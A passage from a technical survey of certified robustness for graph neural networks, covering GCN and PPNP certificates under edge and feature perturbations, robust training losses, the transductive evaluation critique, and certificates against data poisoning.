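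An alternative in the paper's appendix avoids the $N$ runs by assuming that the PageRank of $v$ is 1 and that all its fragile edges are off. This gives a bound of $d_v$ divided by the number of fixed out-edges, which is valid but can be extremely loose. For the same node with five out-edges, two of them fixed, the bound is 2.5. If the node's PageRank is actually 0.01, one deletion uses only 0.005 units, so a budget of one would allow 200 such deletions.

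Schuchardt and colleagues introduced separate costs for adding and deleting edges, which can easily be included in the global constraint as weights on the terms of the sum.

### Results with a global budget

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the relaxation on Cora-ML and Citeseer with an attacker who could only delete edges outside the spanning tree. They used a random sample of 150 test nodes, rather than all test nodes as under local budgets, probably because the relaxation takes more computation. Each pair of target node and rival class needs its own linear program, so 150 nodes of Cora-ML require 900 programs at each budget setting. Under local budgets, 42 runs of policy iteration cover all nodes. A percentage measured on 150 nodes has a standard error of up to four percentage points, though averaging over the five data splits reduces it.

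The experiments on Cora-ML combined global budgets of up to around 200 deletions with local attack strengths of $s=6$, 10 and 12. Adding the global budget made clearly more nodes certifiable than using the local budgets alone. On Citeseer, the global budget made a larger difference at the higher local strength. This is plausible, since a global limit rules out more changes when the local budgets are generous.

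The relaxed program keeps the local constraints and adds one more, so it can never certify fewer nodes than the local method. In experiments it certifies substantially more, even though the relaxation often undercounts how much of the total budget a change uses.

The reviewer who asked about hardness also asked how good the certificate is with a global budget and no local ones. The curve for $s=12$ comes close to showing this, because the local budget there is $d_v+1$, which is more than the number of edges a node has and so never restricts an attacker who only deletes edges. The only limits are then the global budget and the protected tree, and the relaxation still certified more nodes than the local method. There is no comparable test for added edges, which did more damage than deletions under local budgets.

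Bojchevski and Günnemann report how many nodes the relaxation certifies, but not how many of the others they could successfully attack within the budget, so their experiments do not measure how loose the bound is. Hojny and colleagues mention the looser guarantees under a global budget as a limitation of the method. Bojchevski and Günnemann also do not specify whether they corrected the upper bounds for bounces in their experiments. If they did not, some of the certificates may be invalid.

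On random graphs in which every edge was fragile, the running time grew linearly with the number of edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann list several ways to reduce it, such as sharing the preprocessing between targets and stopping as soon as the bound for one rival class is negative. Running the local certificate first also saves time, because the linear programs then have to be solved only for the nodes that fail it.

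## Edge changes on a GCN: node and graph classification

The edge certificates for PPNP rely on the neural network's scores staying fixed while the attacker changes the graph's edges. A GCN has no such fixed scores, because its first layer averages features over the edges and its second layer averages the results over the same edges. A changed edge therefore alters both the weights in the second average and the values they multiply. Zügner and Günnemann (2020) gave the first certificate for this case in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, covering node classification under edge deletions. A second certificate from the same year covers GCNs that classify whole graphs.

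### How one deletion spreads

Under edge attacks, the propagation weights in $\hat A$ are unknown, and a single edge affects many of them. Deleting an edge at node $i$ lowers $d_i$, which raises every remaining weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ that involves $i$.

Suppose a target $t$ has two neighbours, $u$ and $w$. Node $u$ has no other neighbours, and $w$ has three others. The degrees, counting each node itself, are $d_t=3$, $d_u=2$ and $d_w=5$. The attacker deletes the edge between $t$ and $w$.

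| Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ with itself | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| $t$ with $u$ | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| $t$ with $w$ | 0.26 | 0 |
| $w$ with itself | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The weights between $w$ and its other three neighbours also rise, by 12%. In π-PPNP, by contrast, deleting one directed edge changes only one row of the matrix.

Degree normalisation also lets the attacker affect the target by changing edges farther away. In a two-layer GCN, the target's scores depend only on the features of nodes up to two steps away. But the weight of a node two steps away depends on how many neighbours it has, so deleting an edge between it and a node three steps away still changes the target's scores.

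The harder problem is the product of unknowns. Leaving out the constants that each layer adds, the margin of $t$ against a rival class is

$$m_t=\sum_m \hat A_{tm}\,z_m,\qquad z_m=\sum_j u_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_n \hat A_{mn}(XW_0)_{nj}\Big),$$

where $u_j$ is the difference between the second layer's weights for the two classes. The matrix $XW_0$ does not change, so the input to each ReLU is linear in the propagation weights. The outer sum, however, multiplies an unknown weight $\hat A_{tm}$ by an unknown value $z_m$, which itself depends on the weights.

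### A graph that may already contain the attack

The 2019 certificates cover changes that an attacker could make to a clean graph. Zügner and Günnemann assume instead that the attacker has already inserted edges into the observed graph, at most $b$ per node and $B$ in total (they write $q$ and $Q$, as they do for features). Removing these unknown edges would restore the clean graph. If no permitted set of removals changes a node's prediction, the model makes the same prediction for that node on the clean graph.

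This view keeps the search small because the certificate only has to consider removing the few thousand edges in Cora-ML, rather than the millions of node pairs between which the attacker could have inserted an edge. Insertions are also a serious threat, since they caused most of the damage in the tests on PPNP.

The same calculation certifies predictions on a clean graph against future deletions, because the set of reachable graphs is identical. It does not cover future insertions, or past deletions, where the clean graph contains edges that the observed graph lacks. The calculation also treats the trained weights as fixed. If the model was trained on the attacked graph, the certificate covers that model's prediction on the clean graph, but a model trained on the clean graph might predict differently.

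### Optimising the weights instead of the edges

For features, it was enough to let each binary entry take any value between 0 and 1. Doing the same with the entries of $A$ does not make the problem convex, because the propagation weights divide by square roots of sums of those entries. Zügner and Günnemann therefore use the entries of $\hat A$ as the variables instead. They derive constraints on single elements, rows and the whole matrix that every reachable $\hat A$ satisfies.

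The constraint on an element follows from the fact that removals can only lower degrees:

$$0\le\hat A_{ij}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i-b)(d_j-b)}}.$$

In the example above with $b=1$, this limits the weight between $t$ and $u$ to at most 0.71. In the graphs the attacker can actually produce, the weight is 0 if the attacker deletes this edge, 0.41 if nothing changes, and 0.50 if the attacker deletes the edge to $w$. The limit is too loose here because it assumes that $u$ loses an edge but keeps its edge to $t$, which is the only edge it has.

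Element constraints alone would let the optimiser set all the weights in a row to zero, as if the attacker had no budget limit. A row constraint can prevent this. At most $b$ weights in a row can drop to zero and the others can only rise, so the row's sum cannot fall below its original value minus the $b$ largest weights. For the row of $t$, the original sum is 1.00 and the largest weight is 0.41, so the sum stays at 0.59 or more. A constraint on the whole matrix, derived in the same way, limits the total number of removals.

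All these constraints are linear. They also allow matrices that don't correspond to any graph, such as one with a weight of 0.45 between $t$ and $u$, so the result is a relaxation.

### The bilinear program

Replacing each ReLU with the triangle from the feature certificate leaves the products $\hat A_{tm}z_m$ as the only nonlinear terms. With $x_m$ for the weight $\hat A_{tm}$, the problem becomes

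$$\min_{x,z}\ \sum_m x_m z_m\quad\text{subject to linear constraints on } x \text{ and } z \text{ together}.$$

This is a jointly constrained bilinear program. It is bilinear because the objective is linear in each of $x$ and $z$ when the other is fixed. The constraints are joint because the same edge removals determine both $x$ and $z$. For example, deleting the edge between $t$ and $w$ sets $x_w$ to zero and changes the hidden values at $t$ and $w$.

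The reformulation-linearization technique, which worked for the global budget on PPNP, could also replace the products here, but Zügner and Günnemann found the resulting bounds loose. The maximum error is proportional to the range of each variable. If $x$ can vary by 0.5 and $z$ by 2, the linear lower bound on $xz$ can be up to $0.5\cdot 2/4=0.25$ below the true product.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeatedly splits the range of a variable and computes a lower bound for each part. The smallest of these bounds is valid for the whole problem, and it rises as the parts shrink.

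A node might have a margin of $0.1+xz$, where the weight $x$ lies between 0 and 0.5 and the other constraints force $z=4x-1$. The smallest margin is 0.0375, at $x=0.125$. A linear relaxation of the product is at first too loose to decide whether the node is robust, but two splits are enough to certify it.

| Splits | Lower bound for each range of $x$ | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.5: −0.15 | −0.15 |
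| 1 | 0 to 0.25: −0.025; 0.25 to 0.5: 0.10 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.125: 0.0375; 0.125 to 0.25: 0.0375; 0.25 to 0.5: 0.10 | 0.0375 |

In the real problem, each step solves a linear program with standard software. The algorithm also keeps an upper bound on the minimum, which it can get by evaluating the true objective at any point that satisfies the constraints. Zügner and Günnemann designed a splitting scheme for GCNs that converges faster and gives tighter bounds than the standard one.

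Finding the exact minimum may take infinitely many steps because the variables are continuous. The certificate depends only on the minimum's sign, so the algorithm stops as soon as either bound crosses zero. Once the upper bound is negative, further splitting cannot make the lower bound positive.

In that case the method returns "no decision" rather than "non-robust", because the minimum belongs to the relaxed program. Suppose the margin in the example were $0.05+xz$. At $x=0.125$ it is $-0.0125$, so the upper bound is negative and the algorithm stops. But if real graphs can only produce the weights 0, 0.25 and 0.5, an attacker can only reach margins of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.55, so the node is robust. Branch and bound removes the error from the products, but the errors from the ReLUs and from the impossible weight matrices remain. The solution's weight matrix also may not match any graph, so it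 does not directly supply an attack to test.

### Results on citation graphs

On Cora-ML, about 80% of the branch-and-bound runs ended within 50 iterations. Zügner and Günnemann compared the method with a linear relaxation at local and global budgets of (1, 1), (3, 5) and (5, 10). Branch and bound proved many more nodes robust, up to twice as many. The products therefore account for much of the looseness in the linear relaxation.

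Zügner and Günnemann also report that removing a single edge can change the predicted labels of up to 11% of nodes. This figure is safest to read as an upper limit, because their method does not prove non-robustness and some of these nodes may be robust even though it could not certify them.

At a budget of one edge, however, a relaxation is unnecessary. If 40 edges can affect a target node, running the GCN 41 times determines exactly whether its prediction is robust. With up to five removals, there are about 760,000 graphs to check, which is still possible for a few nodes. With up to ten, there are about 1.2 billion, before excluding those that exceed the local budget. The certificate is most useful at larger budgets and for nodes with many edges nearby.

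According to Zügner and Günnemann's code page, reproducing their results exactly may require the commercial solver CPLEX. The open-source solver ECOS is slower, fails on some instances and certifies slightly fewer nodes.

### Classifying whole graphs

In graph classification, each example is a whole graph, such as a protein, and the model assigns it one label. *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi et al., 2020) gave the first certificate for GCNs on this task under both local and global budgets. The attacker may add or delete edges. The model pools the hidden values of all nodes into one vector before it computes the class scores, so the prediction depends on every node and the certificate can't be computed from a small neighbourhood alone.

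Jin and colleagues simplify the GCN in two ways. It has only one graph convolution, and each node takes a plain average over itself and its neighbours, which corresponds to $D^{-1}A$ instead of the symmetric normalisation. They report that the change of normalisation makes no significant difference to performance. The margin of the predicted class $y$ over a rival $c$ is then

$$F(A)=\sum_i a_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}X_{j,:}W\Big)(U_y-U_c),$$

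where $\mathcal N(i)$ contains $i$ and the nodes that $i$ links to, and $d_i$ is the size of this set. The activation function $\sigma$ is either a ReLU or the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. $W$ and $U$ are trained weights, and the pooling weights $a_i$ may depend on the features but not on the edges.

Each term of this sum depends on the out-edges of only one node. If the attacker may change each direction of an edge separately, a local budget therefore lets the certificate treat each node independently, as in policy iteration for PPNP. With the identity as activation, the worst changes at a node are easy to find. The algorithm tries every split of the budget between additions and deletions. Each split fixes $d_i$, so the attacker's best choice is the most damaging edges of each kind. With a ReLU, the edges' contributions are no longer additive, and an exact answer requires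 trying every combination of changes. Three changes at a node give about 4,500 combinations in a graph of 32 nodes and 3.7 million in a graph of 284.

### A global budget without the hardness

The global budget makes the problem hard for PPNP but adds little difficulty here. With a single averaging step, changes at different nodes cannot interact as they do on PPNP, so the only remaining problem is dividing the budget among the nodes.

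Jin and colleagues first compute, for each node and each number of changes $k$ up to the local budget, the lowest value the node's term can take. They then use dynamic programming to combine the nodes one at a time, recording the lowest total for every amount of budget used so far. The following example has three nodes, and the attacker may change two entries of $A$ in total.

| Node | No change | One change | Two changes |
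|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The clean margin is 0.40. An attacker who picks the most damaging change at each step would start at node 2, which lowers the margin by 0.20, and then choose node 1 or 3, which lowers it by another 0.10 and leaves it positive at 0.10. Dynamic programming finds the better attack. After nodes 1 and 2, the lowest totals are 0.40 with no changes, 0.20 with one and −0.10 with two. Using a change at node 3 cannot lower the two-change total further, so the worst-case margin is −0.10, with both changes at node 1. With a ReLU, the second change at a node can do more damage than the first, because the first may only bring a hidden unit up to its threshold while the second pushes it over.

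Once the table is complete, this step's running time grows with the number of nodes times the two budgets. The result is exact for directed changes, whereas the relaxation for PPNP gives a lower bound.

### Undirected graphs

Most graphs in these tests are undirected, so an attacker must change both directions of an edge together. This links the rows of $A$ again, so Jin and colleagues no longer have an efficient exact method. They instead obtain a lower bound by penalizing one-way edges.

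Suppose the clean margin is 0.5, adding the edge $i\to j$ would lower it by 0.6, and adding $j\to i$ would raise it by 0.4. A directed attacker would add only the first edge and reach −0.1. An undirected attacker must add both or neither, so the true worst case is 0.3. Now suppose we add 0.5 to the margin if $i\to j$ is present and subtract 0.5 if $j\to i$ is present. These terms cancel on any undirected graph, so its margin stays the same. But each edge now lowers the total by 0.1, so the directed attacker adds both, and the directed minimum rises to 0.3.

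Any choice of the Lagrange multipliers gives a valid lower bound, and an optimiser can search for the best one. The multipliers add a fixed amount for each entry of $A$, so dynamic programming still solves the directed problem for each choice. Even with the best multipliers, a gap can remain between the bound and the true minimum.

For ReLUs, the table of node terms takes a lot of computation, so Jin and colleagues use a second method. They first replace ReLUs with the upper edge of the triangle, only where a high output would lower the margin and the unit's range includes zero. They then let the entries of $A$ be fractional and replace each node's term with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that is nowhere above it. The remaining ReLU terms are already convex apart from the division by $d_i$, which they handle with a one-dimensional search over the degree.

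As the optimiser approaches the minimum, its current value is always at or above it, but a certificate needs a lower bound. A tangent to a convex function never rises above the function, so the tangent's minimum over the permitted set is a valid lower bound at any step. Jin and colleagues could minimise the tangent only approximately over the tightest set that satisfies both budgets and symmetry. In their experiments they used a slightly larger set defined by simple linear constraints, and its optimum was very close to that of the tightest set.

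### How tight the bounds are, and on which models

To measure the gap, Jin and colleagues also designed an attack that alternates between meeting the budgets and restoring symmetry. It lowered accuracy more than an earlier edge attack for graph classification.

They allowed up to 20 edge changes per graph and set the local budget of node $v$ to

$$b_v=\max(0,\ d_v-d_{\max}+s),$$

where $d_v$ is here the number of neighbours and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such number in the graph. No node can therefore have more than $s$ changes. At $s=3$, about 60% of the nodes in each graph had a positive budget.

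On Enzymes, with models trained for robustness, almost no graphs remained undecided when the activation was the identity. With ReLUs, the undecided share stayed below 20%, and Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the approximation of the ReLU. On NCI1, however, a NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the gap was larger with the identity than with ReLUs at $s=2$ and $s=3$. Jin and colleagues reply that a lower bound can behave this way in individual cases.

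The models have low accuracy. The table gives their accuracy when they use average pooling, the kind that Jin and colleagues certify, and are trained on 30% of the graphs.

| Dataset | Graphs | Classes | Median nodes | Accuracy, ReLU | Accuracy, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 600 | 6 | 32 | 31.6% | 29.1% |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 2 | 27 | 65.0% | 58.3% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 2 | 26 | 67.4% | 64.1% |
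| MUTAG | 188 | 2 | 17 | 68.8% | 65.3% |

The identity, which usually allows the tighter certificate, lowers accuracy by 2.5 to 6.7 percentage points here. On Enzymes, both models misclassify more than two thirds of the graphs, so many of the certified predictions must be wrong. On PROTEINS, the ordinarily trained model with the identity had a certified ratio of 100% at every budget tested. A model that largely ignores the edges would achieve the same, so this result is weak evidence of useful robustness.

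Another reviewer objected to training on only 180 Enzymes graphs. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on 80% of the graphs, and found similar tightness, though the test set had only 60 graphs.

The small size of the graphs also drew criticism, so Jin and colleagues timed the method on DD, whose graphs have a median of 284 nodes. Certifying one graph against one class took 7.3 seconds with the identity activation and 28 seconds with ReLUs, compared with 0.37 seconds and 1 second on Enzymes. The time grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, regardless of the number of edges, because the attacker may add an edge between any two nodes.

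### Deeper models and other limits on the attacker

With a second graph convolution, the problem no longer divides cleanly by node, because a node's final value depends on its neighbours' edges as well as its own. Jin and colleagues sketch a two-layer extension that approximates the margin by a function linear in the propagation weights and subtracts a penalty for the largest possible curvature. They do not test this extension, and they argue that graph classifiers rarely need the second layer.

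Ladner and colleagues object to using the plain average $D^{-1}A$, because a certificate for that model does not cover the standard GCN unless it also accounts for the difference between the two normalisations. Their method keeps the symmetric weights and handles several layers, with edges and features uncertain at the same time. They extend polynomial zonotopes to sets of matrices, which can be multiplied exactly, so the products that Zügner and Günnemann have to split into ranges introduce no new error. However, the description of the set grows with each multiplication, because the number of terms in the result is proportional to the product of the numbers of terms in the two factors.

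Ladner and colleagues also use a different attacker model, in which a fixed list of edges is uncertain and any combination of them may be present. This suits a power grid in which an attacker controls certain lines, but it sets no budget for how many edges can change. With 20 uncertain edges, the certificate has to hold for all $2^{20}$ graphs, about a million, even if a realistic attacker could change only two of the edges.

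Others have changed how the budget measures a perturbation. Schuchardt and colleagues extend the existing GCN certificates to separate costs for adding and deleting edges, as they do for PPNP. In *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats*, Jin, Yu and Zhang argue that counting changed edges ignores isomorphism, where two graphs are identical except for the numbering of their nodes. They instead limit the distance between the structures of the original and perturbed graphs, and again use a convex lower bound for the certificate.

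## Training for certified robustness, and attacks that come before training

At $Q=12$, the feature certificate covers only 17% of an ordinary GCN's predictions on Citeseer. Different training can raise this share. The certificate's lower bounds depend on the model's weights, so training can increase both these bounds and the model's accuracy.

### Losses that include the worst case

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For a labelled node $t$ of class $y$ with clean margin $m_{t,c}$ over each rival $c$, the cross-entropy is $\log(1+\sum_{c\ne y}e^{-m_{t,c}})$. The robust cross-entropy, which Zügner and Günnemann adopt from work on image classifiers, has the certificate's lower bound $g_{t,c}$ in place of the clean margin:

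$$\mathcal L_{\text{RCE}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\ne y}e^{-g_{t,c}}\Big).$$

The lower bound never exceeds the worst-case margin, so the ordinary loss can't be higher than this value under any admissible attack.

The robust cross-entropy never reaches zero. With two classes, a bound of 2.2 gives a loss of 0.105 and a bound of 6 gives 0.0025. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by widening the margins of nodes that are already robust. The model becomes overconfident as a result, assigning a probability near 1 to one class even under the worst perturbation.

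Zügner and Günnemann propose a robust hinge loss that stops at a chosen margin $M$:

$$\mathcal L_{M}=\sum_{c\ne y}\max(0,\;M-g_{t,c}).$$

With $M=2.2$, a bound of 1.5 adds 0.7 to the loss, while bounds of 2.2 and 6 add nothing. The full training loss is this term plus the ordinary cross-entropy, which is computed on the exact network. The relaxed network is therefore used only to enforce robustness, and once every node has the required margin, only the cross-entropy remains.

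The hinge loss can also include unlabelled nodes, which make up 90% of the nodes in these experiments. The method sets $y$ for these nodes to the class that the model currently predicts. Because this prediction may be wrong, a large margin would be undesirable, so Zügner and Günnemann set $M=\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ for unlabelled nodes and $M=\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.20$ for labelled ones. They describe these values as worst-case probabilities of 60% and 90%, which is exact only for two classes. On Cora-ML, which has seven classes, a node with a margin of exactly $M$ over each of the six other classes would have a probability of 20% with the smaller $M$ and 60% with the larger.

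The robust cross-entropy is less suitable for unlabelled nodes. If the model's first predictions are used as targets, the loss trains the model to stay as uncertain as it was about some nodes and to stay just as confident about others, even under attack. Zügner and Günnemann first train on only the labelled nodes until the loss converges, then continue with all nodes.

### Computing the gradients

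Training needs the gradient of the loss, and the loss now contains the solution of a minimisation problem. For the GCN, the dual gives a valid lower bound for any permitted slopes, so training does not have to solve this problem at every step. Computing the bound takes only multiplications, maxima and sorts, which standard software can differentiate. Better slopes and better weights both raise the bound, so one optimiser can adjust them together. With the default slopes, it adjusts only the weights. The ranges of the hidden units also depend on the weights, and recomputing them is the least efficient part of training.

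For π-PPNP, Bojchevski and Günnemann need no dual. The worst-case margin is the smallest of many margins, one per admissible graph, and each is linear in the neural network's scores $H$. Danskin's theorem states that the gradient of such a minimum is the gradient at the minimising graph, as if that graph were fixed. If $\Pi^*$ is the PageRank matrix of the worst graph for target $t$ and rival $c$, then

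$$\frac{\partial m^*_t}{\partial H_{v,y}}=\Pi^*_{tv},\qquad \frac{\partial m^*_t}{\partial H_{v,c}}=-\Pi^*_{tv}.$$

Policy iteration has already found the worst graph, so computing the gradient takes little extra work. In the earlier three-node example, the walker from node 1 spends 20% of the time at node 3 on the worst graph, and the margin is −0.08. Raising the score difference at node 3 by 0.5, from −4.4 to −3.9, therefore raises the margin by 0.1, to 0.02. The same graph is still the worst case, so node 1 is now robust.

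### Results for feature changes

Zügner and Günnemann trained GCNs for $Q=12$ with each loss. The certified share below is the certified ratio at $Q=12$, and accuracy is measured on unlabelled nodes.

| Graph | Loss | Certified share | Average largest certified $Q$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Ordinary | 17% | 6.77 | 67% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 58% | 18.62 | 69% |
| | Robust hinge | 54% | 15.51 | 68% |
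| | Robust hinge, all nodes | 76% | 18.48 | 68% |
| Cora-ML | Ordinary | 54% | 16.36 | 83% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 77% | 38.58 | 83% |
| | Robust hinge | 74% | 32.49 | 83% |
| | Robust hinge, all nodes | 91% | 35.58 | 83% |
| PubMed | Ordinary | 15% | 5.82 | 86% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 62% | 50.68 | 84% |
| | Robust hinge | 62% | 48.56 | 85% |
| | Robust hinge, all nodes | 63% | 47.56 | 86% |

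Robust training raised the certified share considerably on every graph and barely reduced accuracy on unlabelled nodes. Including the unlabelled nodes added 22 percentage points on Citeseer and 17 on Cora-ML, but only 1 on PubMed. The robust cross-entropy gave the highest average budget on all three graphs, probably because it keeps widening margins after the hinge loss has stopped.

Zügner and Günnemann write that an attack with $Q\le12$ "cannot do any harm" to their robust Citeseer model. This overstates the result, since 24% of the nodes have no certificate. A certified prediction can also be wrong. On Cora-ML, 91% of the nodes have a certificate, but the model classifies only about 85% of all nodes, including labelled ones, correctly, so at least 6% are both certified and misclassified.

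On PubMed, accuracy on labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%, close to the 86% on unlabelled nodes. Zügner and Günnemann take this as a sign of better generalisation, although accuracy on unlabelled nodes did not improve. On Citeseer, raising the training budget from 12 to 48 lowered accuracy from 99% to 87% on labelled nodes and from 68% to 66% on unlabelled nodes. Each model they compared was the most robust at the budget it was trained for.

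### Results for edge changes

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the robust cross-entropy and the hinge loss on π-PPNP, against an attacker who can only delete edges. They trained at local attack strength $s=10$ and reported an increase of "around 13%" in certified nodes at that strength, but didn't say whether they meant percentage points. A certified ratio of 50%, for example, could have risen to 63% or to 56.5%. The F1 score on Citeseer rose from 0.70 with ordinary training to 0.72 with the robust cross-entropy and 0.73 with the hinge loss, but the robust cross-entropy certified more nodes.

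Both losses covered only the labelled nodes, which are few in this set-up. Bojchevski and Günnemann suggest adding the unlabelled nodes, which had earlier helped greatly against feature changes on two of the three graphs.

Zügner and Günnemann compared existing methods of training a GCN for certified robustness to edge changes in 2020. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from graphs that an attack has altered, did not seem to improve the certified share on Cora-ML, Citeseer or PubMed. The only method that consistently improved it was their own 2019 training against feature changes, even though that method never changes an edge.

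They call for new training methods but do not show why the feature training carries over. One possible reason is that it widens margins, which would help against any kind of change. Another is that both certificates replace ReLUs with triangles, so training that tightens the triangles could make nodes easier to certify without a matching gain in robustness.

### Testing on the training graph

Most of these experiments use the transductive setting, in which the test nodes already belong to the training graph and only their labels are hidden. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are new to the model. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that the transductive setting can make a defence against evasion look much better than it is.

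Their argument starts from a trivial defence, in which a model stores the clean training graph and, at test time, uses that copy instead of its input. No evasion attack could then change a prediction, and accuracy would stay the same. This model is an optimal solution to the transductive adversarial training problem, but it would be useless on a graph that had changed for legitimate reasons, such as new papers and citations.

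Real models can come close to this defence through self-training, which uses a first model's predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes. Those predictions are made on the clean graph and cover the test nodes, so they leak the clean answers into training. On Cora, Gosch and colleagues found that self-training accounted for most of the robustness that earlier work had credited to adversarial training, and that adversarial training alone could reduce robustness. When they combined the two with a more flexible model, they reached almost perfect robustness under severe attacks, because the model had learned to ignore the edges and memorise which features went with which predicted label.

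Zügner and Günnemann's hinge loss for unlabelled nodes also uses the classes predicted on the clean graph, and their results include those same nodes. They distinguish it from self-training because the predicted classes only serve to enforce a small margin. Every certificate in the table is still a valid proof, but the shares do not measure how many predictions the method could certify for nodes absent during training.

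Gosch and colleagues propose removing validation and test nodes from the training graph and adding them back only for evaluation. *EvA* (2025), an attack paper, also criticizes the transductive setting and reports transductive results only as a supplement.

They also change the model and the attack. Like PPNP, their main model, GPRGNN, scores each node from its features and then averages the scores over the graph. But it learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, so adversarial training can adjust the averaging itself.

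The LR-BCD attack targets many nodes at once under both a local budget, which limits changes per node, and a global budget, which limits the total. Earlier attacks of this kind had only a global budget. On Cora-ML, a global budget of 5% allows 798 edge changes. Most nodes have fewer than three neighbours, so an attacker with no per-node limit could replace many neighbourhoods completely. In a small demonstration, a model trained against such an attacker almost stopped using the edges. LR-BCD ranks possible changes by their estimated damage and accepts each one only if the global budget and the local budgets of both end nodes allow it.

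The table shows inductive results on Citeseer. The attack may change a total of up to 25% of the number of edges the target nodes have, and up to half of the edges at any node. APPNP is an iterative version of PPNP. The last column gives certified accuracy against five edge deletions, computed with randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly altered graphs.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
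|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 4.8% |
| GCN | Adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% | 17.9% |
| APPNP | Ordinary | 72.2% | 48.3% | 36.4% |
| APPNP | Adversarial | 71.2% | 56.4% | 48.9% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% | 69.8% |

Adversarial training helped all three models here. This qualifies the negative result from 2020, though the certificates and training procedures differ. The gain under attack was largest for GPRGNN. The certified accuracy of the ordinary GCN is low partly because the random alterations alone reduce its accuracy to 38.3%.

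### Certificates against poisoned features

Robust training does not protect against poisoning, because the certificates in the loss assume the trained weights are fixed. A poisoning certificate has to include training as an inner optimisation problem.

QPCert, the method of *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, makes this inner problem manageable by considering infinitely wide networks. In the infinite-width limit, training with a hinge-type loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier. For two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the predicted class of node $t$ is the sign of

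$$\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes. The kernel entry $Q_{ti}$ measures how similarly the network responds to nodes $t$ and $i$, and the weight $\alpha_i$, between 0 and a constant $C$, is the influence of labelled node $i$.

Training now means finding the weights $\alpha_i$, which is a convex problem. QPCert replaces this problem with the conditions that every optimal solution satisfies. These conditions involve a few cases, such as $\alpha_i=0$ for a labelled node that the classifier gets right by a wide enough margin, and QPCert encodes the cases with two binary variables per labelled node. Changed features alter the kernel entries, so the conditions also contain products of unknown weights and unknown entries. QPCert bounds each entry from above and below and uses the bounds to replace the products with linear constraints.

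The result is a mixed-integer linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the margin after retraining. With 20 labelled nodes, it has 541 variables, 40 of them binary. The difficulty of solving it depends mainly on the number of labelled nodes, so the method suits graphs with few labels.

The attacker controls the features of some nodes and can move each of their feature vectors by at most $\delta$. This budget is for continuous features, and the experiments use numerical embeddings of paper abstracts instead of word lists. In the backdoor version, the attacker can also change the test node's features.

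QPCert covers GCN, SGC, PPNP and APPNP, among others. The experiments used two-class versions of Cora-ML and WikiCS (a graph of Wikipedia articles), with ten labelled nodes per class. Every GNN had higher certified accuracy than a neural network that ignores edges, even when the attacker could alter all labelled nodes. GIN and GraphSAGE, which sum over neighbours instead of averaging, had the lowest certified accuracy of the GNNs.

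When the attacker altered only unlabelled nodes in the two-class Cora-ML, raising the probability that APPNP's random walk jumps back to the target node increased certified accuracy for attack sizes $\delta$ above about 0.1 and reduced it for smaller ones. More frequent jumps reduce the harm from altered neighbours but also the benefit from clean ones.

The bounds were tight for small $\delta$ and looser for large $\delta$ when compared with actual attacks. The guarantee is deterministic only in the infinite-width limit. For a network whose narrowest layer has $h$ units, the guarantee holds with high probability if $h$ is large enough, and the possible difference in output shrinks only as $\ln h/\sqrt h$.

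LabelCert, a later method, applies the same approach to changed labels. It is exact, again for infinite width, but handles at most a few hundred labelled points. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that runs in polynomial time under certain conditions and applies it to images.

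### Voting over separate parts of the graph

A vote among many models can give a poisoning certificate without any analysis of training. The method divides the training data into $k$ parts and trains a separate model on each, so changing one item affects at most one model. If 50 of 80 models vote for the predicted class and 20 for the runner-up, an attacker has to change at least 15 votes to produce a tie. The prediction is therefore safe against 14 changes, or 15 if ties go to the original class. This global budget can never exceed half the number of models.

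The approach works well on images, but graphs have too little data to divide. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the labels of Cora-ML among 80 GCNs, so each model had about ten labels for seven classes. Accuracy fell from 79% to about 40%. Dividing the edges among more than 50 models left almost no edges in each part.

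Their method, ST-GPA, adds labels and edges within each part. For labels, it first applies label propagation to the few known ones, then trains a GNN and adds its most confident predictions. For edges, it trains an initial GNN on each part and links pairs of nodes that this model confidently assigns to the same class. No information passes between parts, so each change an attacker makes still affects only one vote. The method assigns labels and edges to parts using node features, which it assumes the attacker cannot change.

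With these additions, the accuracy of the ensembles rose to around 70–80%, and their certified accuracy fell much more slowly as the attack grew. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 5% of labels changed, ST-GPA certified 66.5% of predictions as correct, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs, while LabelCert certified 68.7%. With 10% changed, ST-GPA certified 36.2% and LabelCert 32.6%.

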